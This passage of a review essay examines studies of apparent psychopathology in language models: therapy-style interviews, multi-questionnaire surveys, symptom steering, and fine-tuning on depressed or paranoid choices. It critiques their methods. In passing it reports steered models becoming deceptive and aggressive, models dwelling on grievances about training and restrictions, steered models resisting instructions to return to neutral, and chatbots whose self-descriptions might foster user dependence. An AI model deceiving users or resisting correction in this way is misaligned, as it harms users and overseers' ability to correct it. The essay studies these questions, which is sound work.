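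The objection is therefore correct about the anxiety scores. Recognising the test cannot explain the difference, because the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions. The result still shows a disposition, since these models reliably describe themselves as anxious when the interviewer is warm. But their reported anxiety disappears completely when the interviewer is businesslike, which would be unusual in a patient with an anxiety disorder.

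Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models have an underlying feature that is more stable than their scores. The models kept returning to training, evaluation and restrictions, whatever the interviewer's manner, a pattern the researchers call an "alignment conflict schema". Starting a new conversation for every question made little difference to how often these themes appeared (0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.41). The themes were also common when the setting was a performance review instead of therapy.

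Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that sessions with and without a conversational history had the same number of themes in the first answer, 2.33. But neither kind of session has any history at the first question, so the numbers should match whatever the explanation. The relevant finding is that the first answer already contained some of the themes.

A more serious difficulty is that the most stable part of the models' accounts least resembles a disorder. When the researchers told the models to refer to themselves in the third person and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while 60% still mentioned training. Language models are trained, evaluated and restricted, so we would expect one that discusses its own strengths and limits to mention these facts. The shame and fear that make the accounts sound like illness depend much more on how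 the interviewer frames the conversation.

The conversations could still affect users. Someone who confides in a chatbot and is told that it also feels punished and worthless may become attached to it or find their own beliefs confirmed. Khadangi and colleagues raise this risk, but their study had no human participants and so could not measure it.

Interviews are the standard for validating questionnaires, so a psychiatrist could interview the model instead. Anthropic included an external psychiatrist's assessment in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that the psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions and found a "relatively healthy personality organization", with concerns about aloneness and a discontinuous identity. A psychiatrist can follow up on an odd answer, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. But developers train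 models to sound balanced, so a composed manner is weaker evidence of health in a model than in a patient.

### Psychological portraits of 22 models

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey released in November, gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian without a therapist. Five questionnaires measured symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and the others covered personality, hostility, attachment to other people, and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The researchers ran each questionnaire three times at each of several temperatures.

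Most models scored high for neuroticism, and GigaChat, a Russian model, had the highest depression scores. However, the prompt told every model that it was a human taking a psychological questionnaire. The profiles therefore describe the people the models imagined, and many models gave this explanation when the researchers asked how they had chosen their answers. One model, o4-mini, wrote that it had no self on which to base preferences and had answered 1 every time, an extreme case of response bias that still produces a profile.

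Personality scores were more stable than symptom scores, as they are in people. The researchers measured instability by the coefficient of variation:

CV = 100 × s / x̄

where s is the standard deviation over repeated runs and x̄ is the average. This measure exaggerates small changes in low scores. Suppose a model scores 0 for depression in eight runs and x in a ninth. The average is x/9 and the standard deviation is x/3, so the coefficient is 300%, whether x is one point or fifty. That is the highest value possible with nine runs, and it is exactly what the study reports for the least stable scale of GPT-5.4 mini. The highest figure for GPT-5.5, which had six runs, is 245%, the limit for six (100 × √6). In both cases, the model must have scored zero in every run but one.

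Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge that low averages can inflate the coefficient but think the symptom scores were unstable anyway. Other results also make it hard to call any particular model depressed. Models that scored higher on one anxiety questionnaire tended to score higher on the others, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.76. The correlations between depression questionnaires were weaker, and only one was statistically significant.

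They also had fifteen volunteers complete the questionnaires and then give them to the chatbot they used most. Each volunteer's answers correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88, which the researchers take as a sign that models may adapt to their users.

These correlations do not establish that. Each compares one user with one chatbot across 40 scales, and nearly everyone scores higher on certain scales than on others. If most people and most chatbots score high for secure attachment and low for physical symptoms, most users will resemble most chatbots. A better test would pair each user with someone else's chatbot and see whether the correlation falls. When the researchers examined each questionnaire separately, they found no significant association between users and chatbots on any of the five that measure symptoms.

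The paper's title is more provocative than its conclusions. Fedorinina and colleagues use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for a pattern of answers, and they warn against inferring from it that a model has traits as a person does.

### Symptoms that sustain one another

Clinical scales add symptoms together without measuring how one leads to another. In the psychologist Denny Borsboom's network theory, a disorder consists of these causal connections between symptoms. For example, guilt can cause low mood, which can cause hopelessness, which can deepen the guilt, so the symptoms may persist after the original cause has gone. This definition does not require a body or conscious feelings, which makes it easier to apply to a language model.

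Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for such loops in 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They chose six pairs of symptoms, each with one symptom typical of depression and one typical of mania, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity. For each symptom, they found an internal direction that they could measure or use to steer the model.

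The model answered the same 30 questions about the symptoms in each of 50 rounds. When it answered a question, it could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers steered it towards one symptom. They then stopped steering and checked whether the symptoms faded.

Steering towards one symptom activated others, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. Depressive symptoms mostly strengthened one another, as did manic ones, but the links between the two groups were much weaker. The links were stronger and denser in larger models. Steering also changed how models acted in simulated situations. For example, a negativity bias made a model less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive and apologetic.

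Lee and colleagues also told steered models to respond in a normal, neutral way. The instruction was less effective at suppressing several symptoms together than one alone, even after the researchers accounted for how strongly each symptom was active. Larger models were generally better at correcting themselves, but combining symptoms also increased resistance to the instruction more in larger models.

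One of the three other explanations they consider is that the models are matching patterns in their training text. They accept this, but reply that it is compatible with a network of symptoms, because the network could be how the models reproduce the patterns. Another is that the models simply keep their answers consistent in meaning. They argue that a single symptom should then resist correction more than a mixture, but only most of the smallest models showed this.

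The remaining explanation is that the models were playing a character. It was dismissed too quickly, on the grounds that "persona" is too vague to test. The task gives a model 29 answers by one speaker and asks for the thirtieth. If the 29 sound depressed, a model that is good at continuing characters will make the thirtieth sound depressed too, and the symptoms will persist without further steering. Larger models should do this better, which can be tested.

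The same explanation can account for the resistance. On the persona selection model, if a depressed character is three times as likely as other characters to show a given symptom, one symptom triples the odds that the character is depressed, and four independent symptoms multiply those odds by 81. With more symptoms, an instruction to be neutral therefore has to offset a larger shift in the odds.

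Researchers could help separate the two accounts by steering a model towards a healthy character, such as one who loves sailing, and testing whether nautical slang and a taste for rum persist as depressive symptoms do. If they do, self-sustaining traits are a general feature of how models continue text, and the loop itself is not pathological. Depression would then differ from a love of sailing in the harm its symptoms cause.

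### Training on depressed choices

Training can make a similar pattern the model's default. Milano and Marocco did this with two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (May 2026). They used another language model to write 1,000 everyday situations for depression and 1,000 for paranoia. Each situation came with two healthy responses and two unhealthy ones that reflected a DSM-5 criterion, such as feeling worthless or doubting a friend's loyalty.

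One version of each model learned to choose depressed responses, another paranoid ones, and a third healthy ones. The models answered only with the number of an option, so the researchers never trained them to write gloomy text, but the changes still spread to their writing. When asked to complete "I feel", the healthy version of Llama gave "grateful" a 40% probability, while the most likely words for the depressed version included "tired", "sad" and "nothing".

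Milano and Marocco then measured how much probability the models gave to the disordered answers on questionnaires for depression and paranoia. Any training might change a model's answers, so they also trained two Qwen models as controls, one to choose responses at random and the other to choose negative responses that did not follow the criteria for any disorder.

| What the model learned to choose | Depressive answers | Paranoid answers |
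|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative responses | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Random training more than doubled both scores compared with the healthy model, so a modest rise does not by itself indicate a disorder. The negative control, a model that was negative about everything, scored 0.82 for depression. The depressed model scored 0.88, and the two margins of error overlap. A tester using only the depression questionnaire therefore could not distinguish a depression-like pattern from general negativity.

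The paranoia scores do distinguish them, with the generally negative model scoring 0.66 and the depressed model 0.26. This control gives Milano and Marocco good evidence that the depressed and paranoid models learned different patterns, rather than merely becoming gloomy, although they ran the controls on only one of the two models.

The scores do not measure how often a model would give these answers in conversation, because the researchers counted only the permitted answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. A model that gave a 90% probability to refusing, 8.8% to depressive answers and 1.2% to the other permitted answers would still score 0.88.

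They also compare their models with an unmodified Qwen told to act paranoid. It mixed suspicious remarks with reminders that it was an AI, whereas the trained version expressed suspicion without the reminders. They conclude that the trained model was not role-playing. The training did change the model's default behaviour, but it could have done so by making a paranoid character the default, which would also remove the reminders.

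The patterns may also be closer to a stereotype of illness than to illness itself. A language model wrote the situations and responses, and no clinician checked them. Milano and Marocco acknowledge both limitations and do not know how long the changes would last under further training.

### From induced patterns to ordinary models

Together, these experiments show that language models can produce organised patterns that resemble particular disorders. Depressive answers can cluster without paranoid ones, spread from a model's choices to its words, and persist after whatever started them has stopped. Random errors or a general preference for negative words would not produce all of this.

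Medical researchers can make a healthy mouse diabetic in order to study diabetes. The experiment shows that mice have the organs and chemistry that diabetes disrupts, but it doesn't show that ordinary mice are diabetic. Lee and colleagues likewise induced symptoms in language models by steering, and Milano and Marocco did so by training. Lee and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of mental disorders in the clinical sense. Milano and Marocco's questionnaire comparison does not include the unmodified Qwen, so it cannot show how depressed an ordinary copy would appear.

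Even the altered models might not count as disordered. The depressed Qwen behaved as its developers had trained it to, so judged by their intentions it was working correctly. But a company that found the same pattern in its customer service assistant would have good reason to call it a fault.

To find a disorder in an ordinary model, researchers would need to see the pattern arise without steering, special training or a request to play a patient. Gemma 3's distress comes closest, because it begins when a user rejects the model's answers. Researchers could use the methods in these studies to test whether the distress is organised like a disorder, by letting it build and then having the user accept every answer for the next 20 turns. On the network theory, a disorder should sustain itself after the rejections stop. If the distress faded within a turn or two, it would be a severe reaction to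 rejection rather than a self-sustaining state.
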